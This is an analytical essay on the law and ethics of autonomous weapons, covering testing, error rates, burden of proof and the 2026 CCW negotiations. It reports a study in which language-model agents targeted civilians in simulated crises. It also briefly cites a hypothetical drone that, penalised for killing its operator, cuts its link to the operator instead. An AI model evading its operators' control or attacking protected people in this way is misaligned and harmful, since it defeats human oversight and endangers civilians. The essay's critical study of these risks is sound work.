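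*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports a test of this kind. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as agents in 90 multi-turn simulated crises set in three regions of the world. They measured how often the models targeted civilian objects and how often they targeted dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military uses. They also measured the average and largest number of civilian casualties the models accepted.

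All three models targeted civilian objects, breaching the principle of distinction at rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Even at the lowest rate, an army would have good reason not to use one of these models off the shelf.

The results are less useful for comparing models. If the researchers divided the ninety simulations evenly among three models and three regions, each combination had only ten. All three models are also old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The figures for dual-use targets need careful interpretation because an attack on a power station that supplies an army can be lawful. The models were also giving orders in a simulated crisis, which is closer to what a headquarters does than to what a gun at a bridge does.

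Engineers could combine the two methods by letting a language model propose attacks and having a governor check each one before the weapon fires. The governor would then block any proposed attack on a hospital that was on its map. The protection would be much weaker if the governor relied on the model's descriptions of targets, because it would allow an attack on a hospital that the model had described as a barracks.

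### What testers and lawyers can check

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem* (Hartridge and Walker-Munro, 2025) argues that the challenge is to ensure that an autonomous weapons system kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects. It uses a hypothetical from a military AI conference to explain why good goals are hard to specify and why an intelligent system can pursue a foolish one. It then considers what this means for testing and for states' legal duties, including the duty to respect international humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it.

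If a weapon has written rules, a lawyer carrying out an Article 36 review can read them. Engineers can sometimes also prove that the software never sends a command to fire while a prohibition applies. Nallur describes how researchers used a related technique, model checking, to verify that an autonomous aircraft would choose the plan that violated the fewest ethical requirements. But such a proof covers only the mathematical model, which may leave out something important about the world. At the bridge, engineers could prove that the machine never fires at anyone labelled "civilian", but the proof would still hold if the machine mislabelled the child and fired.

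The lawyer can examine a learned system's reward and test results, but neither directly shows what the system learned. One machine may have learned to recognise enemy soldiers, and another to recognise green jackets. If all the enemy soldiers in the tests wore green jackets and nobody else did, both machines will pass. But if a farmer in a green jacket walks onto the bridge, the second machine will mistake him for an enemy soldier. Adding such a farmer to the tests would expose this mistake, but the testers would have to think of that case first. For the same reason, blocking a bad strategy after it appears is not always enough. For example, if the imaginary drone lost points for killing its operator, it could still cut its link to the operator.

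Unpredictability can also be a legal problem in itself. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that the law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks by a method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. A commander who cannot predict what a learned weapon will treat as a target is probably not directing it at anything specific.

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a scoring system to help with these reviews. The US military research agency DARPA funded the work, and two of the four authors are at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The researchers break the claim that a weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until testers can support each one with observations. These observations would come from running the weapon through many variations of the same mission in a simulator. Their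 example is the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi, which Arkin used in 2009.

A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum. Letters record ethical features beyond the law, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths. Arkin and colleagues describe the method but give no scores for any actual weapon. Varying the convoy a thousand times would probably catch more errors than testing it once. But the variations come from a mission description that people wrote, so a weapon could score well and still fail in a situation the description left out.

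### Doubts about encoding values at all

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that no one can fully align a learning robot with human values. They are writing about robots in general, such as household assistants, and identify four difficulties. Someone has to have the authority to choose the values. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values change over time. And engineers may be unable to encode or teach all the exceptions and background assumptions.

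Using the law of war reduces the difficulty about authority, because states have already negotiated the treaties. A government that installed McMahan's or Eggert's principles would not have that advantage. The other difficulties remain even for treaty law. The word "excessive" is open to interpretation, and lawyers' understanding of a rule can change while a weapon in storage still has the old version.

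But the conclusion seems too strong for very simple machines. If a ship's gun fires only at objects approaching faster than any aircraft, its designers don't have to encode much about human values. The argument is stronger for weapons that must interpret people's behaviour, and strongest for those that keep learning after deployment.

van Lier and colleagues think designers should ask when the remaining failures would be acceptable. They compare this to building a playground, where some children will fall whatever the designer does, but nobody should fall from a great height or onto concrete. In their view, designers must limit the remaining risk, justify it publicly, and be willing to reassess it. Part of the justification concerns who bears the risk and whether those people can obtain protection or redress. They want designers to introduce robots in stages and stop if the risks prove too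 great.

This transfers badly to war. Unlike parents, who can see the playground, complain about it and keep their children away, the villagers who use the bridge cannot inspect the enemy's machine or demand its withdrawal, and a failure during the trial stage may kill them. Armies can still follow the advice to limit where a system operates when its designers can't predict everything it will do. For example, an army could keep the machine away from the villagers' bridge without needing a theory of values.

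### Which rules engineers could write down

The rules that philosophers and lawyers have proposed for AWS differ greatly in how easily engineers could represent them and testers could check them.

| Rule | What the software needs | What testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants | Uniform, behaviour, signs of surrender | Results in staged scenes where they know everyone's role |
| Attack only liable people | Beliefs, choices, threats and deception | Very little, since they can't agree on the right answers |
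| Attack only with a just cause | A setting that someone has entered | Whether the setting works, not whether it is correct |
| Never target people | Whether a person is present | Results in staged scenes with and without people |

Specifying who counts as a combatant is difficult but possible in a war between uniformed armies. Testers can dress actors as soldiers and civilians, have some of them surrender, and count how often the weapon misclassifies them. The task is much harder when fighters wear ordinary clothes, because the weapon must then classify people by what they are doing.

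A rule based on each person's individual liability to attack fails at an earlier stage. In a test, two actors could play a willing invader and a deceived conscript with exactly the same movements, and testers with different theories of liability might disagree about whether the weapon was right to shoot.

*The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) lists the usual conditions for going to war: just cause, right intention, legitimate authority, last resort, a probability of success and proportionality. It treats these separately from the problem of building international humanitarian law into a weapon's circuitry. Just cause is the easiest condition to represent, since a single entry could switch the prohibition on or off. Arkin and colleagues reserve one of their letters for assurance about the justice of the war, but a tester would have to make a political judgement to assign it, and no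 simulation can supply that judgement.

A ban on human targets requires the least information about each person, because the machine doesn't have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer or a real surrender from a trick. But it does have to detect people hidden from view, such as the crew of a tank or a child asleep in the back of a truck, and failing to detect a person is weak evidence that nobody is there. Engineers could handle this by listing the few things the machine may attack, such as incoming missiles and drones too light to carry anyone.

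## Whether matching human soldiers is good enough

Testers can stage scenes with actors and count how often a weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, but they also need to know how many mistakes are too many. The rule against shooting civilians doesn't set that limit. A soldier and a machine can be under the same rule, and we can still require the machine to follow it more reliably.

The lowest standard anyone might set is that a machine should do as well as a typical soldier. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* sets a standard close to this for recognising uniforms. Arkin wants machines to do better than soldiers. Simpson and Müller do too, and they also require the risk to civilians to be as low as technology allows.

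A simple argument supports the typical-soldier standard. Suppose an army is allowed to post a sentry at a bridge near a village, and a machine would shoot harmless people exactly as often as he would. Replacing him with the machine leaves the villagers no worse off and keeps him out of danger, so it is hard to see who could object.

Villagers near a guard post could object to a machine that only matches a human sentry. The human makes some of his mistakes because he hurries to protect his own life. A machine posted without soldiers doesn't have that reason to hurry, so if it still kills as many harmless people, the army has missed a chance to spare some of them. The law may support the villagers, since Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires whatever checks are feasible.

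Feasibility doesn't work as the only standard, though. In a crowded city, the best machine anyone can build might still kill more civilians than soldiers would, yet it would meet the standard. The standard can also be too strict if it makes an army wait for a better machine. Suppose soldiers on a border kill ten civilians a year by mistake, today's machine would kill four, and a machine due in three years would kill two. If the army kept using soldiers until the better machine arrived, eighteen more civilians would die over those three years than if it used today's machine.

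*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues) mentions a softer version from British safety law, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". This approach sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The word "reasonably" allows cost to be considered, which makes sense for a factory that pays to protect its own workers, but an army could use it to argue that protecting enemy civilians was too expensive.

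Simpson and Müller's combination seems the best of these, provided that "feasible" means feasible now. It requires a machine to perform better than soldiers, so it matters how well soldiers perform.

### How low a bar soldiers set

Arkin thinks human soldiers do badly enough that a machine could realistically improve on them. Part of his evidence is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). In it, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines anonymously answered questions about their mental health and, for the first time in this series of surveys, about ethics.

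JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third said that torture should be allowed to save the life of a fellow soldier or marine. Ten per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

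These figures are bad, but they don't give an error rate to compare a machine with. Most of them measure attitudes. The ten per cent figure combines soldiers who hurt people with soldiers who damaged property, and it doesn't show how often soldiers shot someone they should have spared. The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* reports that the acting surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, said troops who had such thoughts did not act on them and mistreat anyone. That seems to conflict with the ten per cent figure, unless all of those soldiers had only damaged property.

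The survey also covers only one kind of failing. Pollock said that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. A machine has no anger, so using one would remove that cause of abuse. But the sentry who kills the child with the toy gun may feel no hostility to anyone, and a machine could easily make the same mistake more often than a human sentry would.

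Soldiers' conduct can also improve. After the survey, the Army revised its training to put more emphasis on battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. If the training worked, a machine that behaved better than the soldiers of 2006 might not behave better than those who came later.

The comparison also depends on which soldiers set the standard. An average over all soldiers includes those who abused civilians, and an army can hardly defend its machine by saying that it behaves no worse than a unit with some criminals in it. Kahn's test avoids this problem because it compares the weapon's behavior with that of a responsible soldier.

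### Real soldiers and ideal machines

Heller (2023) makes a broader case than Arkin's in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, thinks rationally, controls his anger and reliably acts on his decisions. He argues that decades of psychological research show that biases, emotions and physical limits badly distort people's decisions, above all in combat. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than human soldiers ever will.

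Some critics object that machines lack compassion. Heller answers that complying with IHL doesn't require compassion, that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion prevents, and that compassion itself sometimes has bad results. The first answer doesn't address cases where soldiers show more restraint than the law requires, as when a sentry spares an enemy cook he could lawfully shoot.

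Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on Heller's article in the Harvard National Security Journal. They say they know of no criticism of autonomous weapons that depends on soldiers being good. They accuse Heller of the opposite mistake, comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine.

Schwarz and Renic examine his evidence. For his claim that machines recognise objects well, he cites a company's own material, which gives an accuracy of 94.78 per cent. For his claim that machines will be better than people at telling real guns from fakes, he cites PatScan, a product meant to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels, which identifies weapons with "nearly 95% certainty". Schwarz and Renic trace this figure to a promotional video.

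They also list things that still cause errors in computer vision, such as bad weather, changes of viewing angle and different actions that look alike. They accept that better data and hardware will probably solve some of these problems, but they call the belief that autonomous weapons will morally outperform people "an article of faith".

The evidence supports them, because a sales video about hotels shows very little about how well computer vision would work on a bridge at dusk. Heller's prediction could still be right, since computer vision changes quickly and any list of its weaknesses goes out of date.

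Schwarz and Renic have another objection that better evidence wouldn't answer. They think it makes no sense to judge humans and machines by the same standard of effectiveness, because IHL assumes an agent who understands what killing is. If they are right, even a machine that never made a mistake would fall short, which is a reason to reject all three standards whatever the error rates.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary weapons, which may be a better test than comparing a machine directly with a soldier. Its example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source it can find and generally can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. Even if the missile works perfectly, as it does in a laboratory, it may destroy a civilian transmitter if a careless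 officer launches it near a town that has one.

The people working with a system can also make its results worse. Schwarz and Renic describe Project Maven, an American system that nominates up to 80 targets an hour for a human to approve, which at the full rate leaves 45 seconds for each. Maven isn't an autonomous weapon while a person still approves its targets, but a fair test of it would count the mistakes that reviewers let through as well as those the software makes.

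Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that democracies may find it easier to go to war if fewer soldiers die. He adds that fewer civilian deaths could have the same effect. Suppose machines halved the civilian deaths in each war, and governments then fought three times as many wars. Total civilian deaths would rise by half, even though every machine had done better than the soldier it replaced. Heller points out that most weapons of the past century have also made war easier, so the problem isn't new, but we still can't tell from a machine's record in battle whether it has saved lives overall.

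### What 98 per cent accuracy means in a crowd

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a system looks at 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters. It flags 98 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians. It flags 49 fighters, but because there are 950 civilians, it also flags 19 of them. Civilians therefore make up 28 per cent of the 68 people flagged.

The result depends heavily on how many fighters there are to begin with:

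| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 (an enemy trench) | 931 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 (a town near the front) | 49 | 19 | 28% |
| 5 (a town far from it) | 4.9 | 19.9 | 80% |

The system has the same error rates in every row, but in the trench it almost never flags a civilian, while in the distant town four out of five people it flags are harmless. If it were right about only 95 per cent of each group, as the PatScan figure could mean, half of the people it flagged in the town near the front would be civilians.

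A machine with nobody to protect could fire only if its target was at least about 98 per cent likely to be a combatant. For its flags to meet that standard in the town near the front, it could wrongly flag no more than one civilian in 950. In the distant town, the limit would be about one in 10,000.

Eggert's proposal that machines attack only people who are morally liable would reduce the share of flagged people who are legitimate targets. If half the fighters in the first town are liable, then 24.5 of the 68 people flagged are, or about 36 per cent.

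A soldier with the same error rates, looking at the same people, would do just as badly as the machine. But a sentry looks only at the few people who come near him, and he may know that the man with the long bundle sells curtain rods. A system that scans a whole town applies its 2 per cent error rate to everyone who lives there.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

Two guards with the same average error rate can still fail in different ways. Suppose that on the same day, a child carrying a new model of toy gun approaches each of a hundred bridges. If a soldier guards each bridge and has a one in a hundred chance of mistakenly killing the child, one child dies on average. If the soldiers' mistakes are independent, the chance that more than five children die is less than one in a thousand.

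Now suppose copies of one machine are at the bridges instead. If one copy misidentifies the toy because of its shape, they all will. The average is still one death, but now there is a one in a hundred chance that the software makes this mistake and all hundred children die, perhaps before anyone has noticed the fault. Blanchard and colleagues likewise warn that a malfunction can set off a chain of unintended attacks.

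Identical machines also have an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy the same day, which nobody can do with a hundred frightened sentries. But if a machine mistakes children for soldiers and its own log is the only record of the deaths, engineers will have difficulty discovering the mistake.

Shared errors may also affect the same kind of person. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Ireland warned that an autonomous system might classify civilian men as combatants because of men's traditional role in war. Suppose that 250 of the 950 civilians in the town near the front are young men, and that they make up 17 of the 19 people wrongly flagged. A young male civilian then has a 6.8 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with about 0.3 per cent for any other civilian. The overall figure of 2 per cent does not show this difference, and under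 the fairness test that Simpson and Müller adopt, the army would have to justify the risk to the young men themselves.

Some lawyers would raise the compliance standard. In their view, an autonomous weapon must follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and must also be free of algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors that disadvantage particular groups.

This is a good reason to publish error rates for each group, but "free of bias" is hard to define. Suppose 45 of the 50 fighters are young men, and engineers make the system equally accurate for everyone, so that it flags 98 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of civilians in each group. Among the young men, it flags 44 fighters and 5 civilians, so about one in ten of those flagged is a civilian. Among everyone else, it flags 5 fighters and 14 civilians, so about three in four are civilians. To make a flag equally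 reliable for both groups, the engineers would have to bring back unequal error rates. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, and soldiers who are more suspicious of young men have already made that choice without saying so.

### How much testing is enough

Blanchard and colleagues want governments to judge autonomous weapons by overall risk instead of accuracy alone. They adapt a framework from climate research in which risk depends on hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. At the bridge, the hazard includes the machine's errors and the weapon it carries, since a small error does more harm with a cluster munition. Exposure is the number of villagers within reach. Vulnerability includes whether they have another road to use, and response includes safeguards like a remote shut-off or a limit on where the machine may operate.

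An unpredictable system may therefore be acceptable if it can do very little damage, and a government has to decide how much risk to tolerate. Blanchard and colleagues would leave this decision to discussion among everyone with a stake in it, but they admit that it's hard to say who that includes internationally. The villagers and the general who wants the bridge closed will probably want very different limits, and only the general is likely to take part in the discussion.

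The framework also accounts for the quality of the evidence. Two systems may both have an estimated error rate of 1 per cent, with one estimate based on thousands of realistic trials and the other on a company's claim. We should treat the second system as riskier.

Realistic trials take a long time when the required error rate is low. Suppose a weapon spares the civilian in all 300 staged encounters. A weapon that shot one civilian in a hundred would still have about a 5 per cent chance of achieving the same result. To rule out an error rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without an error, and the result would apply only to encounters like the ones they staged.

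### Who has to prove it

Since good evidence is scarce, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, Zając argues that opponents of a ban have to show that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, while supporters have to establish any other objection they rely on.

Zając thinks each autonomous weapon should have to pass rigorous compliance tests, in conditions like those it will meet, before any army deploys it. He suspects that many designs, especially those built with machine learning, will fail, and he expects manufacturers and armed forces to press for easier tests.

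But he thinks the burden is easy to meet when the claim is that *no* AWS could ever comply, because a single counterexample refutes it. His example is uncrewed fighters that attack enemy aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Everyone inside an enemy military plane there is a legitimate target, and a pilot in modern air combat can surrender only by bailing out. This is a clearer case of the trench example in the table. An airliner could stray into the zone, but that risk exists with human pilots too, and it doesn't show that every such weapon must be unlawful.

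The other half of his argument is less convincing. Zając says that governments have a duty to defend their citizens, so anyone who asks Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon needs a very good reason. The reason must rest on universally accepted values and be one we could apply to other weapons. He thinks worries about nuclear stability come closest to meeting this standard, though they might justify banning only certain types of autonomous weapons. In his view, arguments about the dignity of enemy soldiers fall far short, because an army that obeys the laws of war already respects its enemies as much as it can.

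Few moral arguments rest on premises that everyone accepts, and that includes arguments for national defence beyond the obvious cases. Zając also assumes that autonomous weapons would bring a large military advantage, and says the debate would lose its point otherwise. That may be true, but the assumption puts the burden on critics without requiring defence ministries to prove that the advantage exists. And requiring critics to use only criteria we already apply to other weapons would rule out any objection to what is new about autonomous ones.

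Zając also believes that the laws of war already balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, so demanding more than the law requires counts the same concerns twice. This argument doesn't rule out holding autonomous weapons to a higher standard than the typical soldier, because the law sets no acceptable error rate and already requires more precautions from attackers whose equipment makes them feasible.

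An army that wants to use an AWS at the bridge should therefore have to show that the AWS makes fewer mistakes there than soldiers would. To do that, the army needs to know how often soldiers make mistakes, which it can't learn from the 2006 survey. It could test human sentries and the AWS in the same staged scenes and count the errors each makes. The sentries would know they weren't going to be shot, so they would probably make fewer mistakes than in war, which would set a higher standard for the AWS.

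## Which rules governments and developers accept

An army that wants to post an AWS at the bridge has to obey the law that already binds its soldiers, plus any rules its own government adds. It doesn't yet have to prove that the AWS would make fewer mistakes than soldiers. States have argued in Geneva for more than ten years about whether to add international rules. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

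### Governments that see no need for new rules

Russia argues most plainly that existing law is enough. In September 2026, its delegate told a preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The United Nations' unofficial transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records him saying that human control helps ensure compliance, but that each state should decide what form that control takes.

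At the same meeting, the United States asked for more work on how existing IHL applies to these weapons, and for states to share information about their own practice. It has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Its own policy is the defence department's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

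The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target. It does require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend ships and bases, and the department can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Soldiers do not go through a comparable review before a patrol. The United States therefore treats autonomous weapons differently from soldiers in how it approves them, but applies the same rules to both on whom they may attack.

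India is less explicit. Just after a UN expert group agreed on the elements of an instrument, India called them a strong foundation. But it warned against stigmatising new technologies or creating a parallel set of rules, and wanted the group to keep deliberating.

There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. The principle of distinction is not limited to particular weapons, so it covers new ones without a new treaty. A rule based on today's sensors may also be out of date in five years. A country that fears invasion will not want to give up a weapon it could use lawfully.

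Eggert's objection that IHL permits wrongful killing applies here. A more practical problem is that two commanders can use the same machine very differently and each claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. One might switch it on for twenty minutes to cover a single road, while the other leaves it running for three days across a whole district. If every government decides for itself what "appropriate" means, the second commander may be fully complying with his country's rules.

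### The ICRC's extra rules

The ICRC agrees that IHL applies but wants rules that go beyond it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that bans them.

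Another clause would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC reasons that other objects, such as a civilian bus borrowed by an army, may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. Under this clause, an autonomous weapon could not attack the truck full of ammunition at the bridge, so nobody would have to decide whether its driver was taking part in the fighting.

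The ICRC also wants to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It sees this as applying the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, so Russia could say that the prohibition adds nothing new. The clauses on people and on military objectives clearly do add restrictions, because under them an autonomous weapon could not attack an enemy soldier on foot or a truck carrying ammunition, both of which a human soldier may attack.

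The ICRC doubts that machines can recognise a surrender, a point its legal adviser Georgia Haines repeats in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Better technology would weaken that objection. But the ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of weapons that target people, and better sensors would make that problem worse. WGCU gives the example of a swarm of drones programmed to kill everyone carrying a poster, which would be more useful to a repressive government if the drones could reliably tell a poster from an umbrella.

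The ban on targeting people would leave the deceived conscript unprotected once he climbed into a tank, as would a rule that lets autonomous weapons attack only property. This looks odd if the ban is meant to respect his rights. It makes more sense if the ban is meant to avoid hitting the wrong target, because a tank is much harder to mistake for something civilian than a person is.

The ICRC's proposals would also permit the uncrewed fighters that Zając uses as his example of a lawful AWS, since enemy military aircraft are military objectives by nature. But the invaded country could not rely on machines alone to stop infantry, so it would still need soldiers at the bridge, and some of them would die.

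Seventy-six states had called for negotiations on binding rules by September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they form a majority. They don't all want the same treaty. Panama wants a new protocol with specific prohibitions and regulations, while Switzerland is open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

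### What the expert group agreed

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent thirty days of formal meetings over three years writing the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group adopted the elements by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

The GGE on LAWS had long failed to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described one as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair explained that the definition in the final version depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for.

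He also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group. The definition covers a weapon that is told to attack any enemy tank it finds and selects the tanks itself. It does not seem to cover an attack on a particular formation that the commander has identified. The distinction will be hard to apply in practice, because a commander at the bridge might point to forty soldiers on the far bank, call them a formation, and let the machine determine which of them to shoot and when.

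Human Rights Watch had praised the draft a few days earlier. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it listed what the paragraph on human control contained:

- a responsible chain of command that can assess compliance with the law and ethical considerations
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the system's targets or mission
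- a way to deactivate the weapon

It urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". After the adoption, the chair and the American delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment". That word order allows the argument that the control need not be human and could be, for example, a software limit on where the weapon operates.

The final text still requires control and human judgement for compliance with the law, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The adopted version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers compliance only with IHL, whereas the draft referred to international law more widely. France noted afterwards that the text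 still lacked, among other things, limits on a system changing its own mission. The restriction to military objectives by nature was already missing from the July draft, before the final week.

These changes favour the governments that think existing law is enough. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Other states can dispute that reading, but the text isn't binding. The loss of "predictability" matters most for weapons that use machine learning. A lawyer can still argue that a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks, but can no longer cite a sentence in which every party to the CCW agreed that the weapon must be predictable.

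### The November review conference

At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About a hundred states supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead.

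The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the parties at least had a mandate "to elaborate within two years". Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with a weaker verb, reported as "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

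Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding treaty remained open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are accurate, but in practice the compromise suits opponents of a treaty, because existing law remains the only binding standard for now and a single state can still refuse its consent in 2028.

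States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines. South Africa, which itself wants negotiations, advised against this because it would split the discussion and leave out countries with different security interests. A treaty that Russia, Israel and the United States did not join would not bind some of the armies most likely to use these weapons, though it might still influence them. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified the mine ban, but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles.

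### Human rights law as the standard

Human rights law sets a stricter rule that states already accept in peacetime. Under IHL, a soldier may kill an enemy because of his status, even if the enemy is asleep or fetching water. Under human rights law, the use of force must be justified by what the person is doing. According to the ICRC's summary, force must be absolutely necessary, a last resort, and proportionate. This proportionality test counts the life of the person under attack, whereas the IHL test counts only the expected harm to civilians.

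The European Court of Human Rights applied the rule in *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995). In Gibraltar in 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, because they believed the three were about to detonate a car bomb. The three were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car. The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the authorities had planned the operation badly and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

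This approach suits autonomous weapons well. The court excused the people who fired but examined the decisions of those who had time to think. If a machine kills the child with the toy gun, a similar court could ask who set the threshold, what tests they ran, and why nobody had planned for toy guns.

Human rights law also comes closer than IHL to McMahan's view of unjust wars. In a 2018 commentary on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that a state whose aggression kills people violates that right. The commentary is not binding, but under its interpretation an invading state would violate the right to life of any defender its machine killed, even if the machine followed IHL perfectly.

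A stricter rule would also partly address the worry Shany and Shereshevsky raise in *Programmed to Obey* that machines will use all the force IHL permits. Soldiers sometimes show mercy that IHL doesn't require, such as sparing an enemy cook. Human rights law would make some of that mercy a duty, which engineers can at least try to program.

But a machine that holds its fire because a rule forbids the shot isn't choosing to be merciful. Any rule will permit the machine to kill some people whom a humane soldier would spare, so Shany and Shereshevsky would still want humans to keep control.

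Here is how the three standards would apply to the invaded country's machine:

| Who approaches | Existing IHL | ICRC's proposal | Human rights law in its peacetime form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing invader on foot | May attack | May not attack | Only if nothing less will save a life |
| Deceived conscript on foot | May attack | May not attack | Only if nothing less will save a life |
| Deceived conscript in a tank | May attack | May attack | Only if nothing less will save a life |
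| Civilian driving ammunition | May attack the truck, driver disputed | May not attack | Only if nothing less will save a life |
| Child with a toy gun | May not attack | May not attack | May not attack |

The obvious objection is that the rule in the last column would make ordinary combat unlawful for machines. Armies bomb barracks at night, shell troops still miles from the front, and shoot at soldiers retreating to regroup, though none of those soldiers is about to kill anyone. If the invaders crossed the bridge without firing, the machine might have to hold its fire until they threatened somebody.

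Supporters could accept much of this, since a machine with no life of its own to protect has less reason to shoot early. They could also say that an armed column advancing on a town already threatens life. But the more they broaden "threat to life" to cover soldiers who might kill later, the more the rule resembles international humanitarian law. If they keep the definition narrow, the defenders will have to use human gunners for almost everything, and the retreating soldiers will be no safer.

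The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that international humanitarian law (IHL) determines which killings in combat are arbitrary. The Human Rights Committee likewise accepts that killings that comply with IHL are generally not arbitrary. Existing human rights law therefore does not stop an autonomous weapon from shooting enemy soldiers. To prohibit this, states would have to agree on a special rule for machines, which they have just declined to negotiate.

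### The Martens Clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the law already restricts them, even without a treaty. They rely on the Martens Clause, which the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

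Lawyers disagree about the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does, so an army cannot argue that whatever a treaty doesn't ban is allowed. On a middle reading, judges should use the principles of humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest reading, a weapon can be unlawful simply because it conflicts with those principles.

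Only the most ambitious reading would ban autonomous weapons outright. Russia and the United States would reply that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons, so there is no gap to fill. Surveys also give only mixed evidence about public conscience, since opposition to the weapons depends on the risk of error and on what rival countries are building.

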